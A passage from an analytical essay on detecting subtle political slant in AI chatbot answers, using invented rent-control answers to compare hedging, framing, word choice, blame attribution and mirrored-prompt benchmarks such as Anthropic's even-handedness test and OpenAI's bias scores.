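| Effect of rent control | Studies | Found a decrease | Found no effect | Found an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often tenants move | 26 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
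| Supply of housing | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Quality of housing | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

On this count, the finding that tenants stay put is more consistent than the finding that supply falls. Among published studies alone, the two are about equal, at 20 of 21 and 9 of 10. A tally gives equal weight to good and bad studies, and moving less isn't quite the same as escaping displacement. Some tenants stay in a flat that no longer suits them to keep a low rent, and Kholodilin lists reduced mobility among the harms. But none of this justifies hedging every claim on side A and none on side B, so the answer's hedging fails proportional treatment as well as equal treatment.

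There is a stronger case for hedging sentence 7 than sentence 2. San Francisco exempted new buildings and still lost rental housing in the controlled ones, which fits the claim that exemptions rarely prevent a fall in supply. But "rarely" requires evidence from many cities, and the answer gives no source.

Liu and Cohan's results cast doubt on the defense that the model hedged because it was less sure. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. They then calculated the average confidence that went with each hedge, for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. The average for a given hedge varied from set to set and was often similar to the averages for other hedges.

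Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When the researchers left those out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So we may learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but little from whether it chooses "possibly" or "probably". This is a reason to calculate the hedge gap by recording whether each claim is hedged, instead of grading hedges by strength. However, the researchers didn't ask about political disputes, where models may hedge for other reasons, such as avoiding offence.

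### Comparing claims with similar evidence

The San Francisco comparison works because the two claims have similar support. To apply the same idea to many answers, researchers can take these steps:

1. List each side's factual claims, without their hedges and attributions.
2. Have people who can't see the original wording grade the evidence for each claim, for example as strong or weak.
3. Calculate the hedge gap separately for the strong claims and the weak ones.
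4. Average those gaps, using the same weights for every model.

Suppose a large set of answers contains 20 strong and 80 weak claims for side A, and 80 strong and 20 weak claims for side B. The model hedges 10 percent of strong claims and 70 percent of weak ones, whichever side they help. It hedges 58 of side A's claims and 22 of side B's, so the raw gap is 0.36. The matched gap is zero because the model hedges equally supported claims at the same rate.

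Now suppose the model hedges 30 percent of side A's strong claims and changes nothing else. The gap is 0.20 for strong claims and zero for weak ones, so the matched gap is 0.10 if both grades get equal weight. This slant is real but much smaller than the raw gap of 0.40. Matching can also reveal slant that the raw gap hides. If one side's evidence is much weaker, a model that hedges both sides equally often favors that side.

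The method depends on the grades, so the graders should include both supporters and opponents of rent control. The claims being compared should also be similarly ambitious. "Rent control helps some tenants" needs less evidence than "rent control reduces the supply of housing", so a fair comparison would narrow the second claim or broaden the first. Moral claims, such as that long-standing tenants deserve security, have no grade, so the calculation should exclude them. For those, we can compare how often the answer attributes each side's values to somebody instead of asserting them.

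On some questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, one side has no strong claims to match with the other side's. Researchers would then have to compare the hedging of that side's claims with the hedging of equally weak claims on other topics.

### Hedging on human rights

Matching is easiest when the claim stays the same and only the people it concerns change. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, wrote 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a group should have the right to a fair hearing. They asked seven models each question about just over 200 national and stateless groups, or 4,738 questions per model. They argue that these rights belong to everyone, so a model has no reason to hedge about any group.

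They use "hedging" to mean referring to an opposing view, so an answer can hedge without using tentative words such as "may". The "opposing perspectives" score in Anthropic's evaluation of even-handedness measures something similar. Three grades count as hedging: giving the opposing view equal weight, mentioning it but playing it down, and only alluding to it. An answer doesn't count if it strongly refutes the opposing view or merely describes how well a country protects the right. Two AI models graded the answers, and an answer counted only if both found hedging.

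Of the models tested, all of which are now old, Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6 percent of the groups and GPT-4.1 for 10.7 percent. The other five, which included two versions of Claude, did so for 2.4 to 7.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged on six of the 23 questions each for Cuba and Singapore, five each for Palestine and the Sahrawis of Western Sahara, and four each for Catalans and Kashmiris. Palestine was one of the groups for which all six commercial models hedged. No model hedged on slavery or torture, and on average the models hedged most on the right to take part in elections.

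Javed and colleagues report that hedging depended significantly on the group for four of the seven models. The evidence is strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro but much weaker for some of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in only six answers, two of them about Palestine. If six hedges fell on groups at random, at least two would land on the same group about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

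The researchers also conclude that a group's identity matters more than whether it is stateless or in conflict. They compare these factors using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. V was above 0.2 for identity in every model and mostly below 0.1 for the other factors. But V tends to be higher when there are more categories. With this many groups and answers, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.21 for identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.31 is well above that, but the 0.205 for both GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash is what we would expect if identity made no difference.

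Changing the wording had a clearer effect. Every model hedged more when the researchers added "Given their history" to the start of each question. The share of groups for which Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged at least once rose from 2.9 to 21.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 2.4 to 10.7 percent. With this wording, hedging depended significantly on the group in all seven models. The phrase adds no evidence about whether anyone has a right to a fair hearing, so a difference in evidence can't explain the extra hedges.

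## Framing and word choice

An answer can treat both sides evenly in order, space and hedging and still favour one of them. This rewritten answer about rent control does so:

1. Many cities have too few homes to rent.
2. Tenant activists say that price controls let some renters avoid the upheaval of moving.
3. Housing economists say that price controls push some family landlords out of the market.
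4. Housing economists say that the controls hand some well-paid tenants a windfall.
5. Tenant activists say that the controls calm some renters' fears of eviction.
6. The right choice depends on what will get more homes built in each city.

Each side gets two sentences, two arguments and 26 words. Every claim contains "some" and "say", so the hedge gap is zero under any definition of a hedge. Neither side's arguments address the other's, and side A's arguments come both first and last, which should help side A if order matters. A stance detector would probably label the whole answer neutral, but supporters of rent control would hardly accept it as a fair account of their case.

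### The frame around both sides

Sentence 1 presents the problem as a lack of homes, and sentence 6 makes construction the test of a good policy. Rent control doesn't build homes, so side A fails that test before it makes its first point. Our measures of space leave out these two sentences, which matter most, because neither belongs to a side.

The table applies Entman's four functions of a frame to the rewritten answer and to one built around tenants' concerns.

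| Function | Rewritten answer | Tenant-centred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | There are too few homes to rent | Rents are rising faster than wages |
| Name the cause | Price controls push landlords out | Landlords raise rents because tenants have nowhere else to go |
| Pass judgement | Some tenants get an undeserved windfall | Some landlords profit from other people's lack of choice |
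| Suggest a remedy | Build more homes | Protect tenants while the city builds |

Side A's own sentences perform almost none of Entman's four framing functions. They mention upheaval and fear, but not what causes them or whether anyone is to blame. A single sentence can perform several of the functions, and many perform none, so Entman criticises researchers who add up positive and negative statements as if readers noticed them all equally.

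A frame can also include two opposing sides while excluding a third. Entman's example is the US debate before the 1991 Gulf War. News reports presented the case for war now and the case for sanctions now with war likely later. Political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the news frame left it out. Counting the words given to each of the two reported sides could have shown perfect balance despite this omission.

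To measure this kind of slant, we could ask supporters and opponents of rent control to write down the problem, cause, judgement and remedy as they see them. Other readers would then mark which side's version of each an answer adopts. On our reading, the rewritten answer adopts side B's version of all four. A fairer answer might say outright that the two sides disagree about what the problem is.

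Most political writing probably has a frame, and a text can have one without being slanted. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for frames in 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, all now old. One human-written summary said that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal". They estimate that about 53 percent of the human-written summaries of political news had a frame, and that the rate was higher for nearly all the larger models.

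Those estimates rely on three GPT models voting on each summary. Experts checked 320 of the votes and found a frame in 78 percent of the summaries the models had labelled framed and in 16 percent of those labelled unframed. The labels record only whether a summary has a frame, so they can't show whether a model's frames tend to favour one side.

Writing everything in a calm tone doesn't solve the problem. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, point out that "The NGOs criticized the US plan" accurately summarizes a furious condemnation but loses its moral force. On 60 test articles, ordinary summaries by Llama-3 70B kept about six of the morally charged words that annotators had marked in each article. When the researchers listed those words and asked the model to preserve them, it kept ten. If one side's case rests on moral outrage and the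 other's on economic estimates, the same calm tone will weaken the first case more, as when our rewritten answer describes losing one's home as "the upheaval of moving".

### Slanted words and slanted facts

"Windfall" is a slanted word. "Family landlords" is more of a slanted fact, because family landlords exist but so do large investment companies, which the answer doesn't mention. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) calls slant by wording lexical bias and slant by choice of facts informational bias. It defines informational bias as tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of people or groups in the news. An editor can usually fix lexical bias by changing a word, but has to add or remove facts to fix informational bias, which requires deciding which facts matter.

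The researchers built a collection of news articles called BASIL to compare informational and lexical bias. They chose 100 news events from 2010 to 2019 and took one article about each event from each of three outlets, Fox News, The New York Times and the Huffington Post. Two annotators, who didn't know which outlet an article came from, marked passages that tended to change a reader's feelings about the story's main figures. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on 1,727 passages, of which 1,249 (72 percent) were informational and 478 (28 percent) lexical. Almost half of the informational bias was in quotations, which let a journalist include an opinion without stating it as their own, as a chatbot can by writing "supporters say".

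A Fox News article about demands to publish the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election mentioned that several Democratic candidates were using petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. Fan and colleagues note that this detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it suggests opportunism. The sentence contains no loaded words, so someone who reads it alone has little evidence of slant.

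The annotators often disagreed about whether such a detail was relevant background. To decide, they looked at the other two articles on the same event. If another outlet had included the detail, it was probably relevant. Slant by choice of facts is harder to detect mainly because the evidence for it lies outside the text. Someone checking a chatbot's answer doesn't start with two other accounts of the same dispute, and would have to collect them from other models or published sources.

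Fan and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to find each kind of bias. Its F1 score for picking out biased sentences was higher for informational bias (43) than for lexical bias (31), but its score for marking the exact words was lower for informational bias (19) than for lexical bias (26). It also had far more informational examples to learn from. Before their discussions, the human annotators agreed less about lexical passages than about informational ones. So BASIL supports only a narrow claim, that slant by choice of facts is harder to trace to particular words than slant by word choice.

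Later programs also struggled with BASIL. *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization* reports many false positives. The 2024 study gives a precision of 31 percent for one version of GPT-3.5, meaning the annotators hadn't marked about seven in ten of the sentences it flagged.

A newer system, described in *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026), is likely to miss omissions. It has three copies of Llama 3.3 70B examine a text for biased wording, evidence and framing, then debate the verdict. The system did well on a standard set of news sentences, with an average F1 of 83 across biased and neutral sentences. But a claim of bias doesn't count in the debate unless the model can quote a passage to support it, which it can't do for omitted material.

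### A list of 38 techniques

Phan and colleagues compiled the most detailed list of ways a model can slant an answer while appearing objective. They built on BASIL and on Recasens and colleagues' study of Wikipedia edits, and they use the list to score and train models. The examples below are ours.

| Category | Techniques | Example about rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Citing only the cities where supply fell |
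| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Calling the policy "price controls" |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Writing "the damage from rent control" as if everyone agreed there was damage |
| Agency and causality | 7 | Writing "evictions rose" without saying who evicted anyone |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Setting "respected economists" against "activists" |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a complaint about landlords with one about tenants |
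| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding long-term evidence from one side only |

Several techniques concern hedges, reporting verbs or the placement of a point. Six others deserve a closer look.

**Issue labels.** A label such as "death tax" or "inheritance tax" favours the side that prefers it. "Price controls" accurately describes rent control, but opponents are much more likely to use the term, while supporters might say "tenant protections". Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that rival labels aren't always exact synonyms and can carry different assumptions. In their experiment, changing the labels in a question moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. A reasonable rule is to use a label that both sides would use. "Rent control" roughly meets this standard, but some disputes have no such label.

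The phrase "the impact of the failed policy" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the policy failed. We can test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether the assumption remains. For example, "The damage from rent control hasn't spread to the suburbs" still implies that there is damage. Readers may not consider whether the assumption is true, because the sentence is about something else.

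**Agentless sentences** leave out who did something, as in "Tenants were evicted." "Evictions rose" goes further by turning the action into a noun. The rewritten answer mentions renters' "fears of eviction" without saying who evicts them, but it says price controls "push" landlords out. To measure this, we can list the harms each side describes and record how often the answer names someone or something responsible. Some agentless sentences are harmless, such as "Rents rose by 8 percent," which sums up thousands of separate decisions.

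**Selective sourcing.** An answer can rely on experts who support one side and ignore equally qualified experts who support the other. The rewritten answer cites economists only against rent control. But Diamond and colleagues are economists too, and their San Francisco study found that rent control helped tenants stay at their addresses. "Housing economists say" could introduce sentence 2 as accurately as sentence 3. The label "activists" adds to the slant by giving readers a reason to discount what follows.

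**Uneven scepticism** means asking more of one side's evidence than of the other's. Suppose an answer says that rent control kept tenants in their homes "in one study of a single city", then says without that caveat that it led landlords to withdraw rental housing. Both findings come from the San Francisco study, so the answer should attach the caveat to both or to neither. Uneven scepticism differs from hedging because the answer may state both findings flatly and object to one of them in a separate sentence.

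**Individual stories.** Phan and colleagues say that news coverage of one person's story tends to direct blame at individuals, while coverage of wider patterns directs attention to the system. If an answer describes a retired teacher who can't afford to repair the flat she lets out, but represents tenants with a percentage, readers will probably remember the teacher.

One weakness of the list as a test of slant is that someone can fault a model however it divides its answer, because the list includes both false balance and giving some arguments more space and prominence than others. With 38 techniques to choose from, a determined critic could find several in almost any text. Phan and colleagues partly guard against this by describing the list as a guide to articulating bias, not a checklist, and by saying which side each technique favours when a writer applies it unevenly.

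### What one answer can reveal

Phan and colleagues hold that bias is detectable only in aggregate, which makes sense for the answers they study because each deals with one subject. An answer that presents two sides already contains a comparison, so a careful reader can detect more in it.

A reader can spot presupposition in a single sentence. To spot slanted source labels, sentences that omit who acted, or uneven scepticism, the reader can compare how the same answer treats the two sides. For example, the rewritten answer calls one side's speakers economists and the other's activists. A second answer helps to show whether the model does this regularly.

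Detecting selective sourcing and omission requires information from outside the answer. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* gives its AI judges a factual account of the event under discussion, so they can check whether an answer left out one side's facts. For rent control, a short list of the main findings on each side would serve the same purpose. Detecting slanted issue labels sometimes requires outside information too, because a reader who has only heard "price controls" won't know that another term exists.

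An AI judge may also be right that a text is slanted without being able to show where. *BAIT* (2026) tested models on 50 news articles, asking them to detect passages that could trigger any of nine cognitive biases in a reader. With one category left out, the best setup gave F1 scores of 0.55 to 0.60 for detecting the biases, close to the 0.64 agreement between human annotators. But detection scores were two to nine times higher than scores for locating the passages responsible. A verdict of "slanted" is hard to check without the passage, so anyone using an AI judge should ask for it and read it.

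### Who gets the blame and who gets the context

Two equally polite explanations can assign blame very differently. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which a model explains why people might think someone in a workplace conflict lacks emotional control. When the question was about a woman, the model attributed this impression to observers, whose gender stereotypes lead them to misread a normal reaction. When it was about a man, the model attributed the impression to his own behavior, because he openly shows strong emotions such as anger.

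Han looks for four features in such explanations:

- **Attribution** is where the explanation places the cause, such as in a person's behaviour, in other people's perceptions or in an institution.
- **Responsibility** is who has to answer for what happened.
- **Mitigation** is whether someone gets the benefit of the doubt or an explanation that makes their conduct easier to understand.
- **Uptake of grievances** is whether the explanation treats a complaint as reasonable, excessive, strategic or merely emotional.

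The features can also slant a two-sided answer. Sentence 5 of our rewritten answer describes the risk of eviction as "fears", which makes the tenants' complaint sound like a feeling, while sentence 3 presents the landlords' complaint as something that actually happens to them.

A difference between two explanations may be justified if the situations differ. Han therefore tests each case in three ways. The surface view changes only the group, for example by asking about a Black employee whom colleagues interrupt in meetings and then about a White one. The structural view replaces the group names with two roles, one with less authority and more risk of losing credibility, the other with ordinary authority. The conditional view restores the groups and adds evidence for or against the suggested explanation, to test whether the model follows that evidence.

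Each case, which Han calls a family, has nine prompts. Two are for the surface view, two for the structural view and four for the conditional view, and the last is about the general principle. The main test has 32 families, or 288 prompts per model, on subjects such as hiring, promotion, parental leave and security screening. The groups differ by age, disability, gender, language, nationality, race, religion or immigrant status.

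Swapping only the group names overstated the difference between groups in 12 of the 32 families on GPT-5.1 and 11 on GPT-5 mini. In those families, the apparent difference became less stable once Han controlled for roles and evidence.

The other 20 families on GPT-5.1 don't all show lasting slant. Han counts a family as stable if all the views agree, which includes families where they all show little difference. The count of 12 is also hard to reconcile with the scores. Each of the 12 needed a surface score of at least 2, so the average over all 32 families should be at least 0.75, unless some scores were negative. Han's main scoring method gives an average of 0.66, so the count may be based on a different score.

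The scores depended heavily on the scoring method. Han had AI judges score the same GPT-5.1 answers in three ways, with higher scores meaning a bigger difference between the two sides.

| Scoring method | Surface | Structural | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older overall score | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Feature-by-feature score (main method) | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Direct comparison of the two answers | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

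A headline number from any one of these methods would reflect the method as much as the model. The surface score is almost three times as high with the older method as with direct comparison. When roles replace group names, the difference shrinks with the older method but grows with the other two. On a smaller set of controversial cases, the feature-by-feature method gave GPT-5.1 a surface score of 1.25, while direct comparison gave it zero.

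A high structural score isn't necessarily a bad sign. The two structural prompts describe different circumstances, so a model that takes them into account should give different explanations. In one prompt family, the first role had a reputation for being threatening and the second didn't. GPT-5.1 correctly mentioned the reputation only for the first.

Two human readers broadly agreed on only eight of 20 selected items. The second reader hadn't seen the first reader's judgements. On another six, they disagreed about whether there was a difference or how strong it was. For one of those six, about women-only spaces, the first reader was highly confident that there was an asymmetry and the second was highly confident that there wasn't. The remaining six items involved patterns that a score for one pair can't capture, such as a model backing away from both sides when the evidence went against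 them.

The review used 20 hand-picked items and two readers, so it can't show how often people would agree in general. Han presents the study as a way to diagnose differences, not as an estimate of how common they are. An AI system helped generate the structural conditions, and nobody independently checked every one as a fact about society. Some of the prompt pairs also weren't proper mirror images. In one pair, the first prompt was about why people might defend a scholarship for Black students, and the second was about why excluded White students might call it unfair. The second answer was mostly about how those students feel, which the prompt's wording partly called for.

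### How far a frame moves readers

Readers can respond to framing even when every fact is accurate. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a 1968 campaign by students who wanted universities to teach more about the histories and cultures of students of color.

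Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and the others read one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data to give the model liberal or conservative opinions. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

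Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI version averaged 3.57, a statistically significant but small difference of 0.14 standard deviations. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the reader of the AI version would be the more liberal about 54 percent of the time. Readers of the liberal version averaged 3.67 and readers of the conservative version 3.36.

When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default version had no statistically significant effect in any group. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative version clearly moved only the conservative readers.

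The comparison with Wikipedia doesn't show that the default version was slanted, because Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline and its articles could lean slightly the other way. The texts may also have differed in clarity. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI summaries of history did better on knowledge tests than people who read Wikipedia articles or experts' blog posts. An AI summary may therefore have more influence simply because readers take in more of it.

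Comparing the AI versions with each other avoids most of these problems. The liberal and conservative versions differed by 0.31 points, which is better evidence that framing affects opinions. The default version's average was closer to the liberal version's, and in further checks GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events also tended to have a liberal framing. That fits a mild liberal lean, although the distances between the averages also depend on how strongly each set of opinions affected the model's writing.

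The summaries recounted an event rather than setting out two sides of a dispute. An answer that includes the opposing case might persuade readers less, or it might persuade them more because it seems fair. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. The experiment measured opinions immediately after a single session, so it didn't test whether they do.

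## Comparing answers to mirrored requests

If a chatbot writes a cautious, weakly argued essay in favour of rent control, it might be slanted against tenants, or it might write all persuasive essays that way. An easy way to find out is to ask for an essay against rent control too. These requests are mirrored, meaning they differ only in which side of the dispute they support. If the second essay is confident and full of evidence, the chatbot is treating the sides differently.

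Any habit that affects both essays equally cancels out in the comparison. But the method assumes that the requests differ only in the side they serve. Like strict consistency, it can also count an honest response to uneven evidence as bias.

### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

Other researchers have reused the test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), because the company released the test's data and grading instructions. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Some requests ask the model to argue for a position or write a persuasive essay. Others ask for a funny story or the research that supports a claim, or ask whether the model would support a policy. One pair concerns the healthcare policies of Democrats and Republicans.

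An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers on three measures. Even-handedness measures whether the model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Opposing perspectives is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for example with a sentence beginning "however". The third measure, refusals, covers requests the model declines.

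The first results, from November 2025, cover models that are now old. The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. The comparison between companies was rough because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

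In September 2026, Anthropic reported results on the same 1,350 pairs in the system card, or testing report, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, the model scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, about 23 pairs failed instead of 69. Most of the gain came on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. In the Claude app, which adds a system prompt, the model was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models and acknowledged opposing perspectives more often than any of them.

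Later models may be even closer to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) quotes Anthropic's score of 99 percent for the three Claude 5.5 models, but its search found no pair count, judge or margin of error for that run. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site, so this is weak evidence. The site also tested two of the models on 36 mirrored pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of them. Even a result of 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent.

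Scores this high show that the models meet the standard, but Anthropic deliberately chose a moderate one. It points out that almost no model would pass if words like "although" had to appear in the same position in both answers, while a test of length alone would miss persuasive language. A moderate standard is reasonable for testing how willingly a model helps each side, but a model can pass even if its two answers differ in small ways, such as where it puts its hedges.

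### OpenAI's scores for single answers

OpenAI took a different approach in October 2025 and scored each answer by itself. Its test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording, with neutral wording in the middle. On immigration, the charged liberal version contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version contains a claim that the country is "being invaded".

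An AI judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer for OpenAI's five kinds of political bias, including asymmetric coverage, the one closest to hidden slant. It then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

At worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had overall scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The three most common problems were asymmetric coverage, personal opinions and amplifying the user's slant. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had more effect than conservative ones.

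That last difference is hard to interpret, because the five versions aren't close mirrors. The mildly liberal immigration question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers to these would differ because the first concerns motives and the second concerns a policy's effects. The charged liberal questions might also be more provocative than the conservative ones. With five more closely matched versions, OpenAI could compare asymmetric coverage across them and see which side the coverage favours, which a scale from 0 to 1 can't show.

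OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most people rarely ask about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75 percent of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic is similar, 0.01 percent of all responses would be roughly 0.17 percent of the political ones, which is still low. But even the answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity didn't score zero for bias, so the number of responses counted as biased depends on where the cutoff is set.

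### Fifty pairs of political counterparts

In May 2026, Phan and colleagues returned to pairs, this time using 50 pairs of left-wing and right-wing counterparts, such as Socialism and Capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, rather than the two sides of one dispute. They put each subject into five templates, such as "Argue that gun control is good", and used each template with four words (good, bad, right and wrong). That gives 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 paired queries, or 2,000 answers per model.

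For sentiment consistency, an AI judge compares the two answers in a pair using the list of 38 slanting techniques and rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For helpfulness consistency, the judge reads each answer separately and marks it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The researchers average each set of marks and report a percentage, where higher is better.

They also ran Anthropic's public pairs on most of the same models, so we can compare the two tests.

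| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks nearly perfect on one test and poor on another. If the three levels of the sentiment score count as 0, 50 and 100 percent, a score of 38.0 means that the judge found at least slight bias in at least 62 percent of the pairs. The results differ partly because the judge checked for 38 techniques, most of which Anthropic's score doesn't measure, but the pairs themselves may also contribute to the difference.

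Scores also depend heavily on how the request is worded. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0 percent for sentiment consistency when the request began with "Argue that" and 18.0 percent when it began with "Tell me how". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6 percent for helpfulness with "Argue that" and 38.4 percent when the request ended with "Don't hold back!" The subjects and the judge were the same each time. A benchmark made mostly of "Argue that" requests would therefore make some models look much better.

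Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 64.7 percent across the two scores and GPT-5.5 averaged 57.2. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 67.5 percent, the highest of any company's model, but its successor, Grok 4.3, averaged 48.4.

### Doubtful mirrors

Some of the 50 pairs work well because they are real opposites, such as Regulation and Deregulation, or Pro-Choice and Pro-Life. But Empathy and Logic aren't opposites. Plenty of people on both sides of politics value both, and a model could describe them in different tones because they are different things. The same goes for Whole Foods, a chain of grocery shops, and Cracker Barrel, a chain of restaurants. The templates also produce requests that are hard to answer at all, such as "Tell me how right Cracker Barrel is".

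The pair Systemic Racism and Rugged Individualism has a worse problem, because the left uses "systemic racism" for something it wants to end. Praising it doesn't help the left the way praising gun control does. If a model agrees to argue that rugged individualism is good but refuses to argue that systemic racism is, the test can mark this as uneven treatment, even though hardly anyone on either side would want an essay praising systemic racism.

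Each pair makes up 2 percent of the score, so ten bad pairs could move it by as much as 20 points, almost the gap between the best and worst large commercial models. An easy check would be to ask liberals and conservatives which pairs they accept as fair counterparts, then recalculate the scores using only those.

We could also pair the existing answers differently. Phan and colleagues already collect answers to both "Argue that gun control is good" and "Argue that gun control is bad", which are requests for opposite sides of the same dispute. We could compare how helpful those two answers are without assuming anything about counterparts. Comparing their tone would be harder, since praise and criticism sound different.

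### A consistency score that doesn't measure consistency

Helpfulness consistency is an average level of help, so it can't show whether a model helps both sides equally. Consider three imaginary models.

| Model | Help for the left | Help for the right | Difference | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only the left | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Half-helps everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
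| Refuses everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The most biased model ties with a perfectly consistent one, and another perfectly consistent one comes last.

A very high average score limits how unequal the help can be. If the average is s percent, the two sides can differ by at most 2(100 − s) points, because neither can score above 100 percent. The limit is 47.4 points for GPT-5.5's score of 76.3 percent and 10 points for a score of 95 percent. The actual differences may be much smaller. Since the judge scores every answer separately, reporting each side's average and the difference between them would take almost no extra work.

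Sentiment consistency does compare the two answers, but Phan and colleagues aren't entirely clear about what it should penalise. They expect a low score for a model that uncritically adopts whatever view the request contains, because each answer is manipulative. Yet a model that praises Islam and Christianity with equal enthusiasm is consistent. If the judge marks it down, the score partly measures how one-sided each answer is, which could be another reason the scores are so low. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model's slants mostly favour the left, mostly favour the right or cancel out.

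### Why a good score doesn't show balance inside an answer

The main limitation of mirrored requests for our purpose is that most of them ask for one-sided text, so they don't test how a model divides an answer between two sides. A model could write equally good essays for and against rent control, pass every such test, and still answer "Should cities adopt rent control?" with the eight sentences we began with.

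Anthropic's opposing-perspectives score comes closer to measuring slant within a single answer, but it measures only whether the answer acknowledges the other side. "Tenant groups claim that these harms can be limited by good design" would count as an acknowledgement, even if the next sentence dismissed the claim. Some of Anthropic's tasks, such as evaluating the evidence for a claim, could also produce two-sided answers, but the even-handedness score compares one answer with the other, not the sides within each.

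Real users seem to ask for information much more often than for advocacy. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people who used Claude for the US elections wanted facts, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for a recommendation or help weighing their options in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A voter today could easily ask a chatbot to explain a ballot measure like San Francisco's 1994 rent-control law, and would probably get a two-sided answer and might have no other source.

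One-sided essays can still help to detect omissions. If a model's essay for rent control gives five good arguments, and its two-sided answer contains only the two weakest, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it left out the other three. Essays for and against could together supply the list of key points needed to calculate each side's coverage. The list would be unfair if one of the essays were poor, but the usual mirrored test can check for that.

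### Asking a two-sided question in opposite wordings

A better test for hidden slant is to ask a two-sided question in reversed form, as we suggested for order, and measure every feature of both answers. "Should cities adopt rent control?" gave us the original answer. Suppose "Should cities reject rent control?" gives this one, which is also invented:

1. Whether cities should reject rent control is a contested question.
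2. Economists have found that it reduces the supply of rental housing.
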